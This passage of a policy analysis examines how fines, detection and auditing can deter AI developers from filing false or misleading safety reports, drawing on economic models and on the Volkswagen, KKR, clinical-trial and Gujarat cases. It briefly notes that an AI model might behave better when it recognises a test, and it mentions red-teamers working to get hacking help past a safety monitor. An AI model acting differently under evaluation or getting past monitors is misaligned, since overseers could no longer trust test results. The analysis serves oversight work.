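The driver would also break even with a fine of €500 and a one in a hundred chance of being caught. This would save the state money on inspectors and courts, while the fine itself only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. AI regulators can raise fines only up to a legal cap, so they depend much more on detection.

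### The honesty condition

Let R be what telling the truth would cost the company, such as the profit it loses while it makes a model safer. If the company lies, the regulator proves it with probability p, and the company then has to do that work after all and also pay a fine, F.

- Telling the truth costs R.
- Lying costs p × (R + F) on average.

Honesty is at least as cheap as lying if R ≤ p × (R + F), which means

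p ≥ R / (R + F)

Only the size of the fine relative to the loss matters. If the fine equals the loss, the regulator has to prove half of all lies. If the fine is a third of the loss, it has to prove three quarters of them. For the developer with a turnover of €10 billion and a loss of €1 billion, the fines discussed so far give these results:

| Fine | Share of turnover | Detection probability needed |
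|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 0.05%, General Electric's rate | 0.995 |
| €47 million | 0.47%, Kingspan's rate | 0.96 |
| €100 million | 1%, the cap in merger cases | 0.91 |
| €300 million | 3%, the cap in the AI Act | 0.77 |
| €1 billion | 10%, equal to the loss | 0.50 |

If the fine were set at General Electric's rate, the developer would do better to lie unless it was almost certain to be caught. A fine sixty times as large would make honesty pay only if the regulator could prove more than three lies in four. If the regulator could prove only one in four, the fine would have to be €3 billion, or 30% of turnover.

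### When the truth comes out too late

The honesty condition assumes that a company caught lying suffers the loss it tried to avoid. General Electric could realistically have suffered that loss, because officials were still reviewing its merger when they discovered the false statement. But suppose a developer lies to avoid a ten-month delay, and the lie comes out two years later, after the developer has replaced the model. The regulator can no longer impose the delay, and an order to withdraw the old model would cost the developer little.

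Lying then costs only p × F on average, so honesty pays if

F ≥ R / p

The fine now has to be at least as large as the loss, even if the regulator proves every lie. For a loss of €1 billion, the fine would have to be at least €2 billion if the regulator proves half of all lies, and at least €10 billion, the developer's yearly turnover, if it proves one in ten.

The next table shows how much the truth could cost the same developer before lying became cheaper, assuming the maximum fine of €300 million.

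| Detection probability | Largest loss if discovery still imposes it | Largest loss if discovery comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | €33 million | €30 million |
| 0.25 | €100 million | €75 million |
| 0.50 | €300 million | €150 million |
| 0.75 | €900 million | €225 million |

The maximum fine is therefore quite effective when little is at stake. Even with a 10% chance of detection, the developer would not lie to avoid repeating €20 million of tests, but it might well lie to avoid delaying its most important product.

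Many cases fall between these two extremes. If discovery imposes k times the original loss R, honesty pays when p × (kR + F) ≥ R. With a loss of €1 billion and a fine of €300 million, k must be at least 0.7 even if detection is certain. A lie discovered halfway through the period of advantage may therefore be discovered too late for the fine to deter it. But k can also be greater than 1. Withdrawing a model that thousands of customers have built into their products could cost a developer twice as much as delaying it would have. In that case, the required detection probability would fall to 0.43.

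### What the simple condition leaves out

These calculations assume that the company is indifferent to risk. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, defended that assumption partly because investors can spread their money over many companies. A slightly lower chance of detection is enough to deter a more cautious company. If a developer worth €5 billion would lose 20% of its value by telling the truth and 26% if a lie were proved, the detection probability needed is 0.77 if it is indifferent to risk and 0.74 if it weighs each further loss as a share of what it has left.

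Other companies may welcome risk. A developer that will go bankrupt unless it releases a model soon has little to lose from a fine it could not pay. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of economic research, notes that a company's wealth limits what a penalty can take from it. Some American companies appear to have exploited this limit by placing their most hazardous activities in subsidiaries with few assets. The AI Act's alternative maximum of €15 million would not deter a start-up that expects to fail anyway.

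The simple condition also assumes that a developer that tells the truth is certain to suffer the loss, but the regulator might read the alarming result and still allow the release. If the developer expects a delay in one case out of five, telling the truth costs it €200 million on average. The detection probability needed to deter lying then falls to 0.40 if the regulator would be just as likely to impose the delay after uncovering a lie, and to 0.15 if it would always impose the delay in that case. Developers that expect officials to overreact to bad news have more reason to hide it.

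The required probability of detection also depends on whether the Commission can impose more than one fine. If it could impose the maximum both for the lie and for releasing the unsafe model, the developer would risk €600 million, and the required probability would be 0.63. If it imposed a single fine of €300 million for everything, the required probability would remain 0.77. If discovery came late, even both fines together would be less than the €1 billion the developer had gained.

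Customers, investors and governments may also punish a developer that lies. Becker's f stands for the monetary value of the whole punishment, so the formula can include a loss of reputation. If exposure cost the developer €700 million in lost business on top of the €300 million fine, the detection probability needed would fall to 0.50. But customers react only if they hear about the lie and care about it. Some would also leave a developer that honestly reported a dangerous result, so telling the truth would cost it money too.

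A company that deals with the same regulator for years has another reason to be honest. Heyes describes a model where the regulator is lenient with companies that passed their last inspection and strict with those that failed it. Companies in the strict group comply partly to get back into the lenient one, so a small fine can have a larger effect than it would on its own. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be years of closer questioning after one false report.

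### Careless errors

The honesty condition applies to a company that knows the truth and decides whether to tell it, whereas a careless company decides how much to spend on checking its statements. Suppose a check costs €1 million and reduces the chance of a false statement from 10% to 2%, and the regulator can prove that a statement is false in half of all such cases.

- With a fine of €5 million, the check saves the company 0.08 × 0.5 × €5 million = €0.2 million on average, so it is not worth the cost.
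- With a fine of €300 million, it saves €12 million and is clearly worth it.

Fines far too small to deter a profitable lie can therefore still prevent careless errors, but only errors that bring the company no advantage, such as copying a score from the wrong column. If checking might reveal a result that would cost €1 billion to report, the company may prefer not to check. Leaving the error uncorrected would cost it 0.5 × €1.3 billion = €650 million on average, €350 million less than reporting the true result.

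Some companies tell the truth even when lying would pay. Heyes points out that statistical estimates usually predict some honest reporting even without enforcement, and that employees or customers may refuse to tolerate dishonesty. The thresholds above therefore apply to a company that cares only about money. Heyes also mentions research suggesting that heavy coercion can weaken people's own motivation to do the right thing, which the thresholds also ignore.

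### Making confession cheaper

A regulator can also encourage honesty by reducing what a developer loses by telling the truth. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modelled a system in which offenders can either confess and pay a guaranteed sanction r, or stay silent and face a larger sanction s with probability p. They confess if r ≤ p × s. The honesty condition is the same inequality, with R in place of r, and R + F in place of s, or F alone if discovery comes too late.

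Suppose 20 out of 100 companies have broken a rule, the fine is €10 million, and the regulator inspects half of all companies. Each offender expects to pay €5 million. If the regulator offers a fine of €5 million or slightly less to those who confess, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before. But all 20 offenders now confess, and the regulator needs to inspect only half of the other 80 companies, which reduces the number of inspections from 50 to 40.

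Kaplow and Shavell also considered offences of differing severity. In the best system, the regulator punishes lying as severely as it can, adds no further penalty for truthful confessions, and inspects companies that report no problem most often. Suppose admitting the worst finding would cost a developer €1 billion, admitting a moderate one would cost €500 million, and being caught lying would cost €1.3 billion in total. To deter lying, the regulator would have to check 77% of reports of no problem and 63% of reports of a moderate one. It would not need to check reports of the worst problem, because nobody gains by falsely confessing to it.

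These percentages hold only if a check always reveals the truth. If checks reveal only 80% of lies, the regulator would have to check 96% of the reports that mention no problem. If the regulator also sometimes wrongly concludes that an honest company has lied, good behaviour becomes less rewarding.

Kaplow and Shavell list several reasons why some offenders stay silent in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, offenders may underestimate the risk or not realise that they have broken a rule, and some know that their own offence is particularly hard to detect. The average chance of being caught can therefore be misleading. A regulator that proves 77% of lies overall might prove 95% in one half of the industry and 59% in the other. In the example of the €1 billion loss, companies in the half with the 59% rate would still do better to lie.

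In 1993, the economist Arun Malik modeled self-reporting when inspections are unreliable and punishment is costly. According to Heyes, Malik found that regulators who required reports could inspect companies less often but would have to punish them more often. Whether society gained depended partly on the relative costs of inspection and punishment.

An AI regulator can only partly reduce the cost of telling the truth. It can waive the substantive fine for a company that admits a problem, but it cannot waive the safety work without allowing the danger to continue. If most of the €1 billion comes from that work, waiving the fine will not reduce R by much.

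### Can a small fine be enough?

*Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth*, a theoretical paper on emissions, shows how a regulator could make honesty the only stable outcome, even if both the fine and the chance of discovering a lie are very small. The regulator asks several companies in an industry what it would cost them to reduce pollution. It then sets the strictest standard consistent with any of their answers, and occasionally inspects a company whose answer would have justified the most lenient standard.

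A company gains nothing by exaggerating its costs if a competitor's honest answer leads to the strict standard anyway. R in the honesty condition is then close to zero, so almost any fine is enough. An AI regulator could use this for questions that several developers can answer, such as what a common safeguard costs. It would not work for a developer's own test results, because no competitor knows what happened in those tests.

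### Penalties that discourage reporting

Harford's model comes closest to a system with separate procedural and substantive penalties. A factory decides how much to pollute and how much pollution to report. It pays a fine for any reported pollution above the legal limit. If inspectors discover that it reported too little, it pays the rest of that fine and a separate one for the false report. American law at the time set fines of up to $25,000 a day for excess pollution and up to $10,000 for falsifying records.

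Raising the fine for pollution made the factory pollute less, but it usually also made the factory hide more of its remaining pollution. Similarly, in the AI example, if stricter safety rules raised the cost of telling the truth from €1 billion to €2 billion, the detection probability needed to make honesty pay would rise from 0.77 to 0.87. A regulator that tightens its safety rules without improving detection should therefore expect less honest reports.

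If the pollution fine is a fixed amount per tonne, and the factory reports some but not all of its excess emissions, a higher fine for false reports makes its reports more accurate but does not reduce its pollution. If the factory emits one tonne less, it can also report one tonne less. The amount it hides stays the same, so it saves the pollution fine on one tonne, however large the fine for false reports is. By analogy, a procedural fine could give an AI regulator better information without making any model safer, unless the regulator acts on what it learns.

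In *Truth or consequences*, Livernois and McKenna (1999) argued that lower fines for pollution can lead more companies to obey the limits. They wanted to explain why so many companies comply when expected penalties are so low. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where the authorities penalised only 21 of 800 known violations in an average year, and the average penalty was $221. That is about $6 per known violation.

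Heyes illustrates the argument with a machine that removes pollution and sometimes gets unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A company that reports this has to plug the machine back in, which costs money. If it also has to pay a large fine, it may say nothing and leave the machine off. Livernois and McKenna found that, under plausible conditions, the cheapest way to achieve a given level of pollution was to set the fine for the violation itself at zero. The regulator can then reserve its penalties for companies that fail to report.

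An AI developer could face a similar choice. Suppose it discovers after release that a model is more dangerous than it thought, and a repair would cost €20 million. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of having to make the repair, pay a fine for the original fault and pay €300 million for concealment. With no fine for the fault, reporting costs €20 million and silence costs €64 million on average, so the developer reports the problem and repairs the model. It would also report if the fine for the fault were €50 million. If that fine were €100 million, reporting would cost €120 million and silence would cost €84 million on average, so the developer would stay silent and the model would remain dangerous.

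A zero fine gives companies less reason to prevent the fault. That may be acceptable for a machine that someone can plug back in within minutes, but it is much harder to accept for a model that could help someone make a weapon before the developer repairs it.

### Spending on concealment

The calculation so far assumes a fixed probability of detection, but companies can reduce it. They can discuss awkward results by phone instead of email, limit the number of people who know, or delete records as soon as the law allows. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argued that theories of law enforcement had largely ignored such efforts. A higher penalty discourages the offence, but it also gives companies that still commit it a stronger reason to cover it up.

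Suppose our developer can spend €120 million to reduce its chance of being caught from 50% to 40%. This reduces its expected loss by a tenth of what it would lose if caught.

- With a fine of €100 million, it would lose €1.1 billion if caught, so concealment saves it €110 million and is not worth the money.
- With a fine of €300 million, it would lose €1.3 billion, so concealment saves it €130 million and is worth the money.

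The developer lies in both cases, because telling the truth would cost it €1 billion. Tripling the fine doesn't prevent the lie and makes it harder to find. The higher fine still makes lying less attractive, since its average cost rises from €550 million to €640 million. With a single lie, a higher fine always raises this cost, because the developer cannot fully offset the increase by hiding the lie better.

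If a developer has several secrets, a higher fine can lead it to tell more lies. Suppose it has a large secret that would cost €1 billion to disclose and a small one that would cost €100 million. For €520 million, it can set up a concealment system that reduces the probability of detection for each lie from 60% to 20%. The regulator can discover each lie separately and fine the developer for each.

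| What the developer does | Average cost with a fine of €100 million | Average cost with a fine of €300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses both secrets | €1,100 million | €1,100 million |
| Hides only the large one, without the system | €760 million | €880 million |
| Hides both, with the system | €780 million | €860 million |

With the lower fine, the developer hides only the large secret. The higher fine makes the system worth buying, and once the developer has it, hiding the small secret is cheap too. The developer then tells two lies instead of one, and the regulator is a third as likely to discover each. These numbers are chosen to produce that result, and with a cheaper or more expensive system the higher fine would not increase the number of lies. But Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, showed more generally that heavier punishment does not necessarily deter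 offenders who can spend money on avoiding it, and may increase crime.

This weakens Becker's case for very high fines. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders spend money to avoid getting caught, because that spending is a waste to society. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) applied similar reasoning to cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In their model, instead of deterring cartels, a higher fine can lead them to overcharge customers more, but only if the authorities also offer leniency to companies that confess.

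A false submission is often already an attempt to avoid detection, because the company is hiding a risk from the regulator. A fine for it therefore sends what Sanchirico calls a "mixed message", encouraging companies to lie less but to hide their remaining lies better. After reading the Sigma-Aldrich decision, which quotes employees' emails at length, one company might decide to answer questions fully, while another might tell its staff to stop writing such emails.

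Large fines also encourage companies to spend more on lawyers. In Heyes's model, companies can reduce a penalty by contesting it, so part of the effect of any increase is more legal spending rather than better behaviour. A developer might pay a fine of €5 million, but it would probably fight one of €300 million for years. If it wins, the lie goes unproved and the detection probability falls.

Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, found that the maximum fine can still be best when offenders conceal their crimes, provided their efforts to hide depend more on how often the authorities punish than on how severely. Even then, tougher enforcement could lead to fewer arrests and more crime.

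## What happened in other systems built on self-reported information?

Other regulators that rely on companies' own reports have long had heavy penalties on paper, but companies have often misreported anyway. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India. False reports there fell by 80% after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and began re-checking a sample of their work, even though the legal penalties stayed the same. Penalties seem to have helped in a few places, mainly where the regulator could easily notice a failure.

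### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. The factories choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300 and paid about $480 on average. Doing the work properly cost about $800 at a typical factory in the sample, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

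The state's pollution regulator could impose severe penalties. It could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report and cancel that auditor's reports on other factories. It could also close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and in the year before the study it cut off about one in ten of the factories in the sample. But officials thought the audit reports were too unreliable to act on, and gave them little more than a formal review.

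The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of the work.
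- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which factories the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories still in the old system, without telling the auditors. The table compares the two systems across all the pollutants.

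| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: factory chooses and pays | about 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New: assigned auditor, central pay, re-checks | about 67% | about 62% | 5 points |

In the old system, auditors reported many false readings just below the limit. For soot and other particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. A factory that narrowly passed probably attracted less attention than one that reported very low pollution.

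Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. The difference therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from better auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Better auditing gave it reports it could believe, so the threat of those penalties probably gave these factories a reason to cut their emissions.

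The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved reporting further. An auditor with inaccurate readings lost up to $350 per audit, in effect a small procedural penalty. The threat of being struck off had not kept auditors honest, but this much smaller loss may have helped once they faced a one in five chance of a re-check.

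Frontier AI developers also choose their outside evaluators and set the terms of access, which creates a conflict of interest like the one in Gujarat. Re-checking is harder for AI, though, because two teams that test the same model may get different scores if one puts more effort into elicitation. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. Developers write most of their safety documents themselves, so changing how auditors are paid would not change the developers' own incentives.

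### Missing results from clinical trials

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors for missing results and for knowingly submitting false or misleading information. The maximum fine was originally $10,000 a day. Inflation adjustments had raised it to $14,724 per study per day by the time of *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres. At that rate, a sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year could owe almost $5 million for one trial.

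The FDA does not appear to have imposed any such fines. In July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table listed eight formal notices and no penalties. The earliest dated notice is from April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. For six of the eight notices, the table records a response letter about three and a half to ten months later. The agency had also sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

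Many clinical trial results are still missing. Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) reports that an FDA analysis found no submitted results for 29.6% of eligible studies. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), an article by a group that campaigns for open trial results, says this was the first time the FDA had contacted most of the institutions about their duty to submit results. The FDA complained that sponsors often fail to disclose negative results, so successful drugs are over-represented in the public record.

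Reporting has nevertheless improved without any fines. In 2016 *The TrialsTracker* put compliance at about one in five. By September 2019 sponsors had reported 41% of due trials on time (1,722 of 4,209), according to figures cited in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. A journalistic investigation cited in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* found that about 32% of 4,768 due trials had no results at all, which is close to the FDA's figure for 2026. These studies counted different trials in different ways, but they suggest a large improvement in the late 2010s and little since.

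Publicity may explain part of that improvement. *The TrialsTracker* introduced a website that ranks companies and universities by how many trial results they have not reported, and campaigners and journalists used such lists to embarrass the worst performers. Federal rules that took effect in 2017 also clarified the duty to report, so nobody can say how much the rankings achieved alone. The FDA has also preferred publicity to fines. When the student group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned it for both, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to start imposing penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

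The FDA could tell which trials were overdue, because sponsors register a trial near its start and anyone can look it up. Under the honesty condition, a fine needs both detection and a regulator willing to punish, and the FDA had only detection. Its record is therefore poor evidence about what fines would do if an agency imposed them.

An AI regulator would find missing results harder to detect than a trials regulator does, because AI developers do not register their tests in advance. If a company ran ten biology tests and reported seven, no registry would show that three were missing. The evidence from trials is also much more about missing reports than false ones. A list of late results does not identify a sponsor that posts incorrect figures on time.

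### Volkswagen's diesel tests

Before carmakers can sell a model in the United States, they must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission limits. The official test follows a fixed laboratory procedure. Volkswagen installed software that recognised this procedure from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them afterwards, so even accurate laboratory readings could give a false picture of the cars. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

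Researchers exposed the scheme without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions. It chose cars sold in the United States as evidence and commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test them. A presentation by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), gives the dates. Between March and May 2013, the team tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in a laboratory and on the road. It submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. On 3 September 2015, the company's engineers admitted to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that they had used a "defeat device".

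The university's analysis raised the questions that led the EPA and CARB to the software, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The regulators' routine checks had not raised those questions. Carmakers tested some used cars themselves, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory, where the software could again recognise the test procedure. Re-checks worked in Gujarat because the auditors had invented the readings. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during a test, so officials needed to test them in a different way instead of just repeating the same test.

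The threat of a fine had evidently not deterred Volkswagen. American law allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. Nobody outside the company knows whether its managers weighed that risk, but the scheme lasted for years, so they would have had some reason to think discovery was unlikely.

It took more than a fine to make Volkswagen confess. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year after the university's report. It admitted the truth once regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The AI Office cannot withhold approval in this way, and it must build a case before it can order a company to withdraw a model.

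Outsiders can test a released AI model much as the engineers tested a Jetta, but they can't test an internal model or a version without the usual safeguards. An AI model might also behave better when it recognises a test, even though no engineer programmed it to. A regulator that found this difference in behaviour would have good reason to distrust the test results, but it would have more trouble than the EPA had in showing that the company meant to mislead.

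### KKR's American merger filings

In the United States, companies must notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission before completing a large merger. They attach the studies and presentations in which their managers assessed competition, and a senior officer certifies under penalty of perjury that the filing is complete. The fine for a violation can exceed $50,000 a day and, unlike the European fine, keeps growing until the company corrects the filing.

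In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), KKR left required documents out of its merger filings for at least ten of these deals, altered documents for at least eight and made no filing for two. One partner told a subordinate to revise a chart "for HSR purposes", meaning for the merger filing, and the subordinate deleted material on "Competitive Behavior". An employee collecting documents for another deal wrote, "I've always been told less is more", and a senior executive agreed.

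In at least one deal, officials became suspicious from reading the filing itself, unlike in the EU cases against General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich. In March 2022 KKR notified a $300 million purchase of TalentNeuron, a company that analyses the labour market, and attached only two of the required documents. The Justice Department pointed out how few documents there were. KKR filed again and added two more, including a report that its investment committee had received before the first filing. The executive who certified the first filing sat on that committee and had seen the report presented immediately before signing. A subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, later produced three more documents, and KKR abandoned the purchase.

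Subpoenas also exposed gaps in many of the other filings. According to the news site PYMNTS, a judge allowed prosecutors to read normally confidential messages between KKR and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

American officials handle roughly 2,000 merger filings a year, so they know roughly what a complete one looks like. The AI Office receives reports from far fewer companies, and those companies test for different dangers in different ways. It may still notice when one developer sends two pages on a subject that its competitors cover in fifty. But a short report is only a reason to ask questions, and in KKR's case officials needed compulsory powers to find out what was missing.

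The Justice Department originally sought more than $650 million, equal to about 12,600 days of violations at the daily maximum of $51,744. On 26 August 2026 KKR agreed to pay $250 million. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the department accepted less than the maximum because KKR was willing to settle and had already introduced a stricter compliance programme. KKR denies wrongdoing and says it acted in good faith. The law firm Wachtell Lipton notes that neither agency has claimed that any of the purchases harmed competition.

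The settlement is not known to be final. The court approved an interim order on 28 August, according to Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026), but still had to approve the final judgment. Under the US Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order* (2026), the public had at least 60 days to comment before the court ruled, and the government could withdraw its consent until then. The government published the proposed judgment on 4 September, so the comment period ran until at least early November. No final approval had been widely reported by early December.

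The case provides little evidence about whether large fines deter. The settlement is more than 20 times any earlier penalty of its kind, so KKR had no reason to expect anything near $250 million when it made its filings. The lawsuit may have prompted the new compliance programme, which would count in favour of penalties, but there is no public evidence yet that KKR's later American filings are more complete.

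It is also unclear whom the penalty will punish. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), KKR told investors that outside law firms would reimburse the whole amount and that the payment would have "no financial impact" on the firm. The reimbursement may make law firms search their clients' files more carefully, but it gives KKR's own employees much less reason to change. Law firms can file only the documents they are given, and the complaint describes an executive who advised against sending certain documents to KKR's own antitrust lawyers. If an AI developer could pass on a fine in the same way, the calculation in the honesty condition would no longer apply to the people who know the test results.

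### British fines for withholding information

Under *Part 3 Mergers* of the Enterprise Act 2002, the British merger authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can fine a company that ignores a formal request, alters or destroys a document it has to produce, or supplies materially false or misleading information without a reasonable excuse. The maximum fine is now 1% of worldwide turnover, plus up to 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the CMA about a merger can also go to prison for up to two years.

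The CMA can also reject a merger notice during its initial review of 40 working days if it suspects that the information is false or misleading, as Steptoe's *Duty to Make Full Disclosures Under the UK's Merger Control Regime* explains. The companies then have to notify again, and the delay may matter more than a fine to a company in a hurry.

Until recently, the CMA's fines for failing to answer information requests in merger reviews were small, with a fixed maximum of £30,000. In 2020, Amazon paid £55,000 for two failures to produce documents on time during the review of its investment in the food delivery company Deliveroo. The CMA could impose larger fines on companies that broke an order to keep two merging businesses separate. In October 2021, it fined Facebook £50.5 million under that power, almost all of it because Facebook had deliberately refused to report fully on whether it was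 obeying such an order after buying Giphy, a library of animated images.

Four years earlier, the European Commission had fined Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information. The British offence was different, because Facebook withheld information openly and argued that the CMA was asking for too much. But the earlier fine had not made Facebook cooperative with another regulator.

The most recent British example comes from consumer protection, where the CMA gained similar powers in April 2025. It imposed a procedural penalty of £473,000 on Euro Car Parks, a private car park operator, for not responding to a request for information. Blake Morgan's *First consumer law procedural penalty issued by CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA had not opened an investigation or found any breach of consumer law.

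Euro Car Parks eventually took significant steps to provide the information, so the CMA decided against a daily fine, according to CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* (2026). The company has appealed to the High Court against the fine it did receive, and need not pay until the court decides. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the CMA had issued 29 requests under the new regime by February 2026. This was its first fine. Companies may well have answered the other requests because of the threat of a fine, but most businesses answer official letters anyway.

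Failure to reply is the easiest offence for a regulator to detect, because the regulator knows which replies are due. A procedural fine should therefore work well against an AI developer that ignores the AI Office. The British record is much less useful for judging whether a fine would work against a developer that replies on time but leaves out its worst result.

### Where penalties may have improved reporting

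The strongest case for penalties comes from the clinical trial law, even though the FDA has hardly enforced it. In June 2016 the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine set up a programme to get its researchers' trials registered and reported. Keyes, Atri and Nuamah (2018), in *2097 Johns Hopkins School of Medicine ClinicalTrials.gov Program challenges and successes*, report that the number of trials with late results fell from 111 to 9. The benefits they list include avoiding fines, which were then $11,569 per study per day, and protecting the school's federal research grants.

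Johns Hopkins thus appears to have taken the fine seriously although the FDA had never imposed one. A large institution with lawyers and compliance staff may respond to the possibility of a fine, at least when the duty is clear and cheap to fulfil. The main cost of posting overdue results is staff time, which is far less than an AI developer would lose if an honest report delayed its main product. The school also had its grants and reputation to consider, and it volunteered its own success story, so its experience may not be typical.

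British universities provide a rough comparison. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the universities' trials with results due on the American register had none posted. Only four of the trials were subject to the American law. About 30% of trials that the law does cover lacked results in 2026.

A legal duty backed by a fine therefore seems to make a considerable difference, even when the regulator never collects the fine. The comparison exaggerates that difference, because British universities may have published their results in journals or on other registers, and because the American figure includes drug companies. Studies cited in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* found that industry-funded trials complied better than those funded by the US government. Drug companies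 need FDA approval for their products, which gives them a reason besides the fine to stay on good terms with the agency.

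## When is an AI evaluation or risk report misleading?

An AI safety document is misleading if it would lead a reasonable official to believe something that the developer's own records contradict, even if every number in it is correct. A regulator can often prove this from test logs when the claim is specific, but can rarely disprove a judgment such as "the risk is low". In the best-known dispute under California's SB 53, OpenAI defended itself partly by calling its own safety rule ambiguous, and the state has announced no penalty.

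### Incorrect, incomplete and misleading

The EU's AI Act forbids all three. Suppose a developer's log shows that a model answered 41 of 100 test questions correctly.

- A reported score of 31% is incorrect.
- If the AI Office asked for every result and the developer sends only this one out of five, the answer is incomplete, even if the other four were unremarkable.
- A claim that 41% is the most the model can achieve is misleading if the developer knows that it scores higher with ordinary software tools.

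Officials can call an answer incomplete only if they know what it should have contained. The Commission has to specify what it wants when it requests information, but reports that nobody requested are harder to judge. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a two-sentence summary might be enough. California also bans only statements that are materially false or misleading, so an omission breaks that rule only if it gives readers a false impression of something important.

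### How accurate results can mislead

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how easily omissions can make a report misleading. The card discloses many awkward details about OpenAI's tests of this coding model, and it would have been misleading without several of them.

One such detail was that the testers had used earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. They spent more than 3,500 hours trying to get forbidden hacking help past OpenAI's safety monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests used earlier models and said the results for the new model might differ, though probably not by much. Without that note, readers would have assumed that the testers had attacked the new model.

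In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The score belonged to a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The released version ranked far lower. Meta's announcement called the tested model an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. Meta's claim was about quality, but a developer could just as easily report the safety scores of a version it does not release.

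Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-thinking wholly or partly refused to answer 30% of the questions, which lowered its score even though a refusal does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. If a model knows 70% of the answers but refuses 30% of the questions at random, it will score about 49%. A developer that reported 49% as the limit of the model's ability would mislead the regulator. OpenAI avoids this by counting refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

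The number of attempts matters even more. OpenAI ran each of its hacking challenges 16 times and measured how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.9¹²), so both figures accurately describe the model. For dangerous abilities, the higher figure is the cautious one to report. A developer could mislead officials by running a test repeatedly and reporting only the lowest score. If the runs average 57% with a standard deviation of five points, the lowest of ten will be about 49%.

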